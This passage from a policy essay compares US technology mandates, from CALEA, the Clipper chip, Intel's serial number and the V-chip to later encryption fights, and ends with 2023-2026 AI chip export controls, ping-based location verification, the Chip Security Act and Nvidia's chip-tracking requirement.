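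The FBI could not show how many investigations had suffered from the delays. It told the 2004 auditors that police had described serious problems at its technical meetings, but the auditors found no significant references to them in the minutes. Courts authorised 1,359 wiretaps in 2002, up from 1,058 in 1995, excluding foreign intelligence cases, but nobody counted the taps that police had decided not to request. Of the 641 agencies in the 2006 survey that did no electronic surveillance, only eight blamed a carrier's inability to do it, while 146 said they could not afford it.

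The slow work on landlines probably did limited harm, because suspects had moved to mobile telephones. Portable devices accounted for 88 per cent of the wiretaps authorised in 2004. Four landline companies in areas with heavy wiretapping said that only a small share of their intercept orders, from under 1 per cent to about 6 per cent, required CALEA features, although high fees and missing software may have discouraged requests. The FBI gave the auditors 23 examples of failed taps, and none involved a landline. Sixteen involved push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie service that some cellular companies had introduced before they could tap it. The Inspector General advised the FBI to reconsider spending its remaining money on old landline switches.

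### Internet services and Salt Typhoon

By then many calls were moving to the internet, which Congress had largely exempted from CALEA. In August 2005 the FCC extended the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. Its *Section 107(c) and Section 109(b) Petitions* (2006) confirmed 14 May 2007 as the compliance deadline. The D.C. Circuit (2006) upheld the extension over one judge's dissent, and EFF's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* argued that the extension contradicted the exemption.

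In 2024 US officials disclosed that a Chinese state-backed hacking group called Salt Typhoon had broken into several American carriers, stolen call records and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. The carriers' wiretap systems had produced valuable information for the hackers to steal, but the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency did not say that the hackers had entered through those systems. The FCC ruled in January 2025 that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against such intrusions, but it withdrew the ruling that November, saying it had misread the law.

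## Later cases that test the explanation, 1996 to 2016

Clipper and CALEA differed in at least eight ways that might explain why one failed and the other succeeded.

| Difference | Clipper | CALEA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | None | Every carrier had to comply |
| Market concentration | Companies all over the world could make encryption | Four companies made most switches |
| Existing regulation | Export licences only | The FCC and the states already regulated carriers |
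| Public money | The FBI bought 9,000 telephones | Congress authorised $500 million for carriers' costs |
| Substitutes | Other encryption, or none at all | Hardly any for local telephone service |
| Foreign customers | Vital to computer companies | Unimportant to local carriers |
| Visibility to the user | Customers had to choose the device | Customers never saw the switch |
| Encryption | The whole point of the product | Carriers did not have to break their customers' encryption |

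Comparing Clipper with CALEA can't isolate a cause, because the two cases differ in eight ways and all eight favoured CALEA. Any one of these differences could be the whole explanation, and so could any of the 247 combinations of two or more. Later cases help because they combine the same conditions differently. For example, if a feature failed even though a dominant company backed it, then market concentration is not enough to make a feature succeed. A single case can disprove the claim that a condition is sufficient, but it can't prove what caused the result.

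### Intel's serial number

In January 1999 Intel, the world's largest chipmaker, announced that every Pentium III processor would carry a unique serial number. Gladman (1999), in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, describes two accompanying machine instructions. One let software read the number, and the other blocked further reading until the processor's next reset. Intel planned to leave the number readable by default so that companies could recognise a customer's computer over the internet. Owners could turn the feature off, but it came back on at every restart.

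No law required the serial number, and it did not let anyone read encrypted messages. Everyone who bought the processor got one, so Intel did not have to persuade anybody to choose it. A single design decision could put the serial number into far more equipment than the Clipper programme ever reached.

Privacy groups called a boycott, and Intel gave way within hours. CBS News' *Intel Bows To Privacy Concerns* reports that the company promised free software to start the feature in the "off" position. In a letter to Intel's chief executive, reproduced in ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), critics still objected to the number, even if it was off by default, because websites might come to expect or even require it. According to IT World Canada, privacy groups also asked the Federal Trade Commission to force a recall, arguing that browsers and other programs could secretly switch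 the number back on. By Gladman's description, such a program would have had to wait for a restart, which was a minor obstacle.

Intel kept the disabled feature in the Pentium III but reportedly left it out of its next processor design. An anonymous Intel source said the feature's benefits did not justify the damage to the company's reputation.

The boycott was too new to have cost Intel noticeable sales, so the company was responding to bad publicity and perhaps to a fear of losing customers later. It also had little to lose by retreating, because the processor number was not very useful for its main advertised purpose. The number identified a computer, whereas an online shop usually needs to identify a person. Intel might have held out longer for a more valuable feature. Still, its dominance did not protect a voluntary feature from protest, and it meant that protesters had only one company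 to pressure.

### The V-chip

Congress did require new televisions to contain the V-chip, though parents did not have to use it. The chip reads a rating code that broadcasters send with each programme. Parents enter a password with the remote control and choose which ratings to allow, and the chip blocks everything else (Congressional Research Service, 2007). According to the Congressional Research Service, the requirement applied from 1 January 2000 to every new television sold in the United States with a screen of 13 inches or more.

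The requirement put the chip into homes quickly. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence* (2001) reported that 40 per cent of American parents owned a television with a V-chip by July 2001, and the share would keep growing as families replaced older sets. But only 17 per cent of those owners, or 7 per cent of all parents, used the chip to block programmes with sexual or violent content.

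Ignorance explains much of this. Next TV's *Ratings top V-chips as screens* reports that 53 per cent of parents who owned a V-chip did not know it. That leaves about 19 per cent of all parents who knew they had one, and a little over a third of those used it. Awareness did not improve much with time. In a later Kaiser survey of 1,008 parents, reported by Fox News, about four in ten owners knew they had the chip, and nearly half of those said they had used it. That is under a fifth of all owners, even though the question apparently covered any past use.

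The Christian Science Monitor's *TV, kids, V-chips* reports that four out of five parents worried about their children seeing too much sex and violence. More than half of all parents had consulted the ratings when choosing programmes. This was simpler than programming a television and worked about as well if a parent was in the room.

The police also used CALEA's wiretap features less than they might have, but mainly because carriers charged high fees or had not activated the software. The V-chip was free to use once a family owned the television, but it depended on people who often did not know it was there. A legal duty on manufacturers could not fix that, although more publicity might have.

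The V-chip is an easy test for a mandate. It did nothing until the owner turned it on and then served only the owner, so nobody had a strong reason to buy a television without one. Manufacturers still included it without anything like CALEA's $500 million fund, so a mandate does not always need public money to get a feature installed.

### The FBI and the internet, 2010 to 2016

By 2010 many Americans were communicating through services that CALEA did not cover. OpenNet Initiative's *U.S. Tries to Make It Easier to Wiretap the Internet* (2010), a copy of a New York Times story, describes a plan to require all such services, including BlackBerry, Facebook and Skype, to be able to carry out wiretap orders and unscramble encrypted messages. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, toured Silicon Valley that autumn and asked companies not to lobby against the plan. NDTV's *FBI pushes for easier monitoring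 on Internet*, a syndicated story from 2013, reports that the plan stalled inside the Obama administration because the Commerce Department and other agencies worried about its effect on innovation.

In February 2011, the FBI's general counsel, Valerie Caproni, made a milder case to a House subcommittee. She testified in *Going Dark* (Caproni, 2011) that the problem required neither fundamental changes in encryption nor a redesign of the internet. She described a two-year investigation of an international gang that smuggled cocaine and arms. Its leader, a former police officer, deliberately used services that could not be tapped. Investigators broke up the drug business but could not prosecute the arms business.

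Some legislators were unconvinced. In the hearing record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Going Dark* (2011), John Conyers objected that "back doors" would make communications less secure and could hurt American companies competing with foreign ones. Bobby Scott said that some of the companies named in the press had received no specific complaints from the police. The FBI had faced the same doubts about its evidence in 1992.

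Caproni also thought the industry's structure had made wiretapping harder. She said that a handful of large companies using fairly standard technology had served most telephone users in 1994, but that a customer might now use several services at once, some based overseas. Susan Landau, a computer scientist who testified at the same hearing, later pointed out in Lawfare's *Susan Landau on Obama Administration's New Wiretapping Proposal* that the company carrying the signal was often not the one running the service, and that sometimes neither could read the message. A duty on a few large carriers would therefore have missed much of what the police wanted.

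In 2013 the FBI proposed a different plan. Companies could design their services as they liked, but a company that still did not comply with a wiretap order after a warning and 30 days to consult the government could face fines starting at $25,000 a day. The FBI also dropped its demand that companies always keep a key to their users' messages. Landau complained that the plan moved the cost of wiretapping to private companies, whereas under CALEA the government had at least paid to modify old switches. This plan did not become law either.

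Phones were a better test of concentration, because Apple and Google supplied the operating systems for nearly all of them. In September 2014 Apple announced that its new system would encrypt the contents of a locked phone so that the company could not open it, which made police access harder. Google soon announced a similar plan. *Smartphone Encryption and Public Safety* (2015), a report by the Manhattan District Attorney's Office, cites Apple figures showing that 91 per cent of Apple devices in use ran the new system or its successor by 19 October 2015. The change had taken 13 months, whereas carriers had loaded CALEA software on only 42 per cent of landline switches after nine years. Updating a phone is much easier than modifying a telephone exchange, but the comparison still shows how fast a concentrated industry can move when the supplier wants the change.

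The District Attorney's Office wanted Congress to require that every smartphone sold in the United States be unlockable by the designer of its operating system. It said this differed from Clipper because companies would hold the keys and could return to methods they had used until 2014. The office wrongly described Clipper as compulsory, but its proposal did look more like CALEA, because the duty would have fallen mainly on two companies and would have restored access that the police had only recently lost.

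In October 2015 James Comey, Mueller's successor, told the Senate that the administration would not seek legislation for the time being, The Washington Times (2015) reported. Two months later, attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The Justice Department obtained an order requiring Apple to write software to open an attacker's iPhone, and Apple replied that only Congress could authorise such a demand. Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, released a draft bill in April 2016.

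The U.S. Senate's *Compliance with Court Orders Act of 2016* went much further than CALEA. It covered makers of devices and software, communication services, and anyone who provided a way to process or store data. A company that received a court order would have had to provide readable data, or the technical help needed to obtain it, if its own product had scrambled the data. App stores would have had to ensure that the software they distributed could comply. In a statement published by Lawfare, Feinstein argued that the bill would only make companies obey court orders.

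The draft provided for reimbursing companies' reasonable costs and, like CALEA, did not let officials require or prohibit a specific design. The limit on design mandates gave little protection to a company whose customers alone held the keys. It could not produce readable messages, so it would have had to change its design or break the law.

The White House declined to support or oppose the bill, according to Reuters' *White House Not Backing Encryption Legislation, Say Sources* (2016). By late May it had no chance of passing. Reuters' *Here's Where The Push for Encryption Law Is Months After FBI Hacked* (2016) attributes this largely to a split in the administration, where technology advisers and the Commerce and State departments disagreed with Comey and the Justice Department. The CIA and NSA were ambivalent, partly because they feared a law would interfere with their own encryption work.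 Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator who had supported the FBI, changed his mind after intelligence officials briefed him, and the Democrat Ron Wyden promised a filibuster. The FBI had also found another way into the iPhone and privately admitted that the phone contained nothing of value.

In November, The Washington Times (2016) reported that Manhattan prosecutors saw "precious little progress". Their office alone counted 423 locked Apple devices.

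The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whose work Jarvis and Martin discuss, calls companies such as Apple "surveillance intermediaries". He says they can resist by insisting on formal legal procedure, designing products they cannot unlock, and using their political influence. Apple did all three, but the divisions within the government probably did as much to stop the bill. Large telephone companies also resisted in 1992 but did not prevent CALEA.

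### Did CALEA pass because it left encryption out?

Congress may have accepted CALEA partly because carriers did not have to break their customers' encryption. Officials expected encryption to be a separate fight. *The Digital Telephony Act (CALEA)*, an MIT course page by Abelson, Fischer and Costello, quotes declassified documents that describe the telephone bill as a "beachhead we can exploit for the encryption fix". It adds that Louis Freeh, the FBI's director in 1994, intended to ask for another law if encryption began to obstruct wiretaps. The House Judiciary Committee also listed protection of subscribers' right to use encryption among the bill's privacy safeguards.

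The exemption was probably necessary. A duty to decrypt everything would have given carriers a reason to control what customers attached to their lines, and the computer companies would have had to fight the bill again. No American proposal to make companies guarantee decryption became law between 1994 and 2016, but there were few such proposals, and most had other weaknesses, such as the 2016 draft's enormous scope.

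Leaving encryption out was not enough to get a new mandate passed, though. In 2011 the FBI said it needed no fundamental change to encryption, and in 2013 it agreed to let fully encrypted services continue, but Congress passed neither a mandate nor the proposed fines. The FBI's 1994 concessions on scope, cost and design seem to explain its opponents' change of position better than the encryption clause does.

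Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, suggested a related explanation to Jarvis and Martin. He thought technology companies and privacy groups usually win when they work together, and that privacy groups are much weaker alone. This fits the American cases well. Companies and privacy groups opposed the FBI together in 1992 and 2016, but the 1994 concessions split them. Abelson and colleagues note that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center still opposed the revised bill after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had accepted it. CALEA's narrow scope therefore reduced the number of companies it bound and also divided the people who might have stopped it.

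### Which differences mattered most

Scholars have mostly tried to explain the failure of key escrow by itself, and they disagree. Jarvis and Martin consider the computer industry's fear of losing foreign customers the most important cause. Pednekar-Magal and Shields (2003) emphasised the conflict between the White House and Congress, and thought Congress would have ended the policy if the administration had not. Their view has some support, since a House committee recommended a bill to relax export controls in 1997 (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Report 105-108*, 1997), but Congress never passed it. Other scholars, including Brantly, attribute the failure at least partly to Matt Blaze's discovery of a flaw in the chip. Jarvis and Martin reply that the policy lasted about three years after the discovery and that nobody they interviewed considered the flaw decisive.

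Across these cases, a legal duty best explains whether companies installed a feature and kept it working. Carriers and television makers, which had such a duty, put wiretap functions into new switches and fitted the V-chip. Intel, which had none, disabled its serial number, and most of the computer industry lost interest in key recovery, which was also voluntary. The duty on carriers worked even though the FBI had trouble enforcing it. CALEA required the bureau to show a court that it had no alternative to an enforcement order. Caproni explained that when a carrier could not carry out a tap, the bureau usually built the tool itself, and could then no longer show this.

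But Congress's willingness to impose a legal duty also needs explaining. The next most important factors are probably existing regulation and the lack of substitutes. Carriers were used to government supervision, and their customers could not easily leave. The telephone industry had both conditions, so we cannot tell from these cases which was more important.

Dependence on foreign customers was almost as important. It gave computer companies a strong reason to oppose key escrow, and Jarvis and Martin think it influenced Apple too, since Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had made companies keen to show their independence. The encryption exemption was about equally important. It removed a major obstacle to CALEA, but the FBI's later failures show that the exemption alone was not enough to get a law passed.

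Public money helped persuade the carriers to agree in 1994, but it mattered less for installation. By the carriers' own account, their newer switches complied even though the government paid for little beyond the software. The 2016 draft failed even though it also offered compensation.

Visibility is harder to rank. Most people never saw CALEA's software, and many parents did not notice their V-chips, but Intel's serial number was just as hidden until privacy groups publicised it. A hidden feature avoids the need to persuade each buyer, which was a serious problem for Clipper, but it can still become controversial very quickly.

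Market concentration ranks last among the explanations for why a feature was adopted, although it made a law much easier to administer once one existed, as the FBI found when it bought CALEA software for the carriers. A law on phone encryption would have been even easier to administer, because Apple and Google would have done most of the work, but Congress still did not pass one.

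## Rules for AI chips and cloud computing, 2023 to 2026

With AI chips, the US government mostly wants to know where the hardware is and who is using it, whereas the FBI wanted telephone equipment to give it access to private conversations. The government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also issued the key recovery rules, introduced the first controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those controls a year later.

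These controls depend heavily on paperwork. An exporter finds out who will receive the chips and applies for a licence if one is required for that destination or customer. Once the chips have arrived, BIS cannot reliably learn where they go next. This gap led to proposals for location verification, meaning any method of checking that an AI chip is in the country it was sold for.

As of 5 December 2026, no American law required location verification for AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which would require some form of it, was expected to become part of the annual defence bill. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had decided under political pressure to make some foreign customers use its tracking software. The main new rule in force, on cloud computing, limited whom data centres could serve but did not require any new function in their chips.

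### How restricted chips reach China

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common smuggling method. A shell company in Malaysia or another country that can legally import the chips buys them, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that a shipment might contain anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were also reaching China through purchases by universities.

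Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and counting in H100s accounts for differences between chips. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The range is wide because most successful smuggling leaves no public trace. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

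BIS has few people to investigate a trade that spans so many countries and companies. In June 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS require companies to report every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. That would give investigators a better paper trail, but a shell company could still lie. CNAS also recommended that chip designers add software that would let an owner prove that a chip was not in China.

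### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite navigation works badly for locating chips because its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The signals are also easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the cost of the equipment for faking them at about $200, and considers internet addresses unreliable too. It prefers ping-based verification, which times a chip's signed reply to a known server to calculate the chip's maximum distance from that server.

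Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur has bought an Nvidia chip, and an inspector wants to check that the chip is still in Malaysia. The inspector controls a "landmark" server in Singapore, about 300 km away. The server sends the chip an unpredictable number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends back. The signature proves that this chip replied, and the server records how long the exchange took.

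Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be in China, although it could be in Indonesia or southern Thailand.

In this example the signal needs only 3 milliseconds to travel directly to Kuala Lumpur and back. Indirect cables, network equipment and the chip's own calculations can easily account for the other 7. Such delays make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, can delay its reply but cannot get it back through fibre in less than 26 milliseconds.

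The signature keeps the smuggler from leaving an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for the chip. That computer would have to forward each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the chip to sign it, and the added delay would be detectable. The smuggler could avoid the delay only by copying the secret key out of the chip, so the method depends on how well the chip protects its key.

An inspector with several landmarks can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. IAPS says such methods can locate a device to within 10 to 1,000 km. That is usually enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but checking chips near a border is harder. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive the reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a move across the border. Even a short delay in a local network could make an honest owner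 fail the test.

Assuming that signals travel at the speed usually seen on the public internet gives smaller circles, but it is safer to assume the full speed of light in fibre and install more landmarks. IAPS warns that a well-equipped smuggler could exploit the slower assumption by using dark fibre, private cable that avoids most of the usual congestion and detours. If the inspector assumed 100 km per millisecond, a reply from Shenzhen in 26 milliseconds would seem to come from at most 1,300 km away, half the true distance.

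A smuggler's easiest option is to stop the chip from replying to pings. An honest owner's chip may also fail to reply because it is in storage, under repair or on a network with no internet connection. Ping-based verification can give strong evidence that a chip is outside China, but officials cannot conclude from a missing reply that the chip is in China. To investigate, they need a register of where each chip should be and inspectors to check in person.

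### What checking would cost and achieve

IAPS concluded that a software scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It would not need new hardware in the chips, because modern AI chips can already prove their identity. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. James Petrie, a computer security expert at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show its processors already have the necessary key built in.

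The $1 million figure looks low beside another IAPS estimate that Transformer reports, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million would pay for ten servers for four years. That may be enough to show that chips are outside China, which requires fewer landmarks than locating any chip anywhere. Renting existing servers would also reduce the cost, and the H100 demonstration used Google's.

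Either way, the servers would cost little compared with the value of the trade they are meant to detect. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months, about 80 times the higher annual estimate. Running the system would also mean paying people to keep the register accurate, protect the software from tampering and investigate suspicious results.

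*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious than IAPS, which had said that timing checks could be "invaluable" to investigators. The study concludes that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also finds significant shortcomings that limit the method's effectiveness and "ultimate net value", and says that these have had too little attention.

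The two groups agree about much of the method. CSET compared the options by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were, and favoured a central ping-based system with physical inspections to follow up leads. Pings are cheaper than inspections and easier to extend as the number of chips grows. But the more a scheme depends on inspections, the further its total cost rises above the price of a few servers.

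If a scheme covered a million exported chips and 1 per cent were silent each month for innocent reasons, officials would have 10,000 silent chips to explain. Many would be in the same buildings, so this might require only a few hundred inquiries, but smuggled chips would be hidden among them. BIS could spend much of its time on broken equipment. But a building where 2,000 chips went silent on the same day would be an excellent lead, and BIS has no comparable way of finding one now. The method is therefore likely to be more useful against large shipments than against people who carry a few chips in a suitcase.

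CSET recommends letting companies try different methods first. BIS could then mandate the best ones or keep the choice open. CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip has changed owners several times. It also wants an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the landmark servers, because a company that profits from selling chips has a conflict of interest when it checks on its customers.

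### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, first planned rules both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The bill he and seven other House members introduced on 15 May 2025 focused on tracking. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that it would require companies such as Nvidia to include location technology in their chips before exporting them. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a Senate version the same month, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan supported exploring the idea.

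The current text is more flexible than that description suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that were already feasible when the act passed.

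The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, hardware or a physical measure. There are about four options, including ping-based verification, periodic audits at the customer's site and, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), statements by the companies themselves. The department could apparently satisfy the act with audits alone, although people usually call it a chip-tracking bill.

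Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audit visits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. A customer who knew the date could borrow or move equipment beforehand. She also objects to the one-year deadline. The original bill allowed only 180 days, which critics considered unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. A software scheme would be quicker, and IAPS thought six months might be enough.

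Nvidia has campaigned against building "kill switches" into chips, which would let somebody disable them remotely. The bill's supporters reply in a fact sheet, *The Chip Security Act*, that the act explicitly forbids such mechanisms, but the clause they quote says only that nobody may read the act as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The Commerce Department therefore could not use the act to demand a kill switch, but a company could still add one voluntarily, and another law could require it.

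A smuggled chip would therefore probably keep working after officials noticed it was missing. The act would help them identify the seller or the shell company, refuse future licences and perhaps prosecute somebody. These penalties might deter a cloud company that expects to buy more chips, but they would do much less to deter a shell company that plans to disappear.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. The committee announced the result in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of the bill's Republican sponsor, Bill Huizenga, and the legislative record copied in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's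 *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote instead, but the record is probably right.

### Can the industry do it?

Chip companies had opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, joined other trade groups in asking the committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" requirements and to have the technology reviewed first. In March 2026 the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

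Foster challenged this in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November. According to Newsroom America's summary, he said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) adds that Foster had not asked the company why it was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

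Foster sponsored the bill and is the only source for the conversation, so his account would be weak evidence by itself. But it agrees with the H100 demonstration and with Nvidia's statement that its chips can already collect the necessary data. The association's word "infeasible" is hard to defend if it means the chips cannot answer a ping. "Untested" is fairer, because nobody has run such a system across many countries against smugglers trying to defeat it. Foster's account does not settle CSET's doubts about whether the results would justify the effort.

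Nvidia's worry about losing foreign sales is easier to understand. Soon after the bill appeared, Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company publicly denied that they contained back doors. A timing check does not read a customer's data or reveal an exact address, but a foreign buyer might still dislike equipment that communicates with a server approved by Washington, regardless of what the check reveals. If enough buyers felt this way, Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would benefit, although Transformer described them in 2025 as far behind in quality and scale.

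Despite these objections, the bill's supporters tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version.

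On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip measures to the final defense package, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last legislator whose approval the three bills needed and that the final text could appear within days. The most prominent of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

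The Chip Security Act is presumably still one of the three. If so, it has a very good chance of becoming law, but both houses must still pass the final text and the President must sign it. The Commerce Department would then have until about the end of 2027 to impose its first requirement. The choice between pings and audits, which matters most for chip designers, would still be undecided.

### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

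Location verification does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, because the chips are where the exporter said they would be and would pass every location check. To deal with this, the government has to control who can rent from the cloud provider.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained certain powerful AI models. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The rule now in force relies instead on export law, which applies to foreign data centres through the American chips they contain.

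In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies then spent more than a year unsure which parts of the older guidance still applied.

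BIS filled some of the gaps in 2026. In January it set conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China. One condition, recorded in the Federal Register, required the recipient to screen its remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. Another limited a product's total shipments to China and Macau to half of what American customers received. In May, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), the bureau confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences too. A Chinese firm therefore could not avoid the controls by buying chips through its own office in Singapore, but it could still rent chips owned by another company.

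On 15 November BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using remote access to get around the controls on shipments. Its press release says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule took effect on 19 November, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

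Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that anyone who exports or re-exports covered chips, or transfers them within a country, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is located.

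"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, a small part of a large AI data centre.

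A provider cannot avoid the rule by dividing its customers among several buildings. If it used 400 H100s for Chinese companies at each of two sites, each site would supply about 6.3 million units of TPP. If the sites were networked to share work as a single system, BIS would count them together, and the total of 12.7 million would be over the limit.

The rule also applies when a company changes how it uses its chips. If a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and later offered 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, it would need a licence for the new use, even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had nothing to do with the original export. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster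 thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements could be challenged.

A separate part of the rule applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS added a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. No licence is needed if the recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence to build a data centre in Malaysia with these chips, but an American competitor does not.

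These provisions do not require chips to verify their location, but they bring many more foreign data centres into the licensing system. BIS has already shown in its China rule that it can attach conditions to a licence. It presumably would not need to wait for Congress before asking an applicant in one of the five countries to accept location checks.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers monitor chips in different data centres, in December 2025, seven months after the Chip Security Act was introduced. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool's data could also indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* later reported that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to be official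 Nvidia partners.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, which it said would help against smuggling and diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also promised to apply the new remote-access rule to its servers worldwide. A new compliance chief would report to both the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

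No law obliged Nvidia to require the tool, but the company was under pressure. The cloud rule had taken effect 11 days earlier, and the Chip Security Act was moving towards inclusion in the defence bill. On 1 December members of the House questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours, and the Senate Banking Committee had called him to a public hearing on 3 December. Congress was also investigating his undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips and was suspected of diverting them to China. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

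Fleet Intelligence seems to work partly like the ping-based systems that IAPS and CSET studied. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system combines data from the servers with the time their messages take to travel, and covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) says Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement. It also cites CSET's finding that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to identify the country except near a border.

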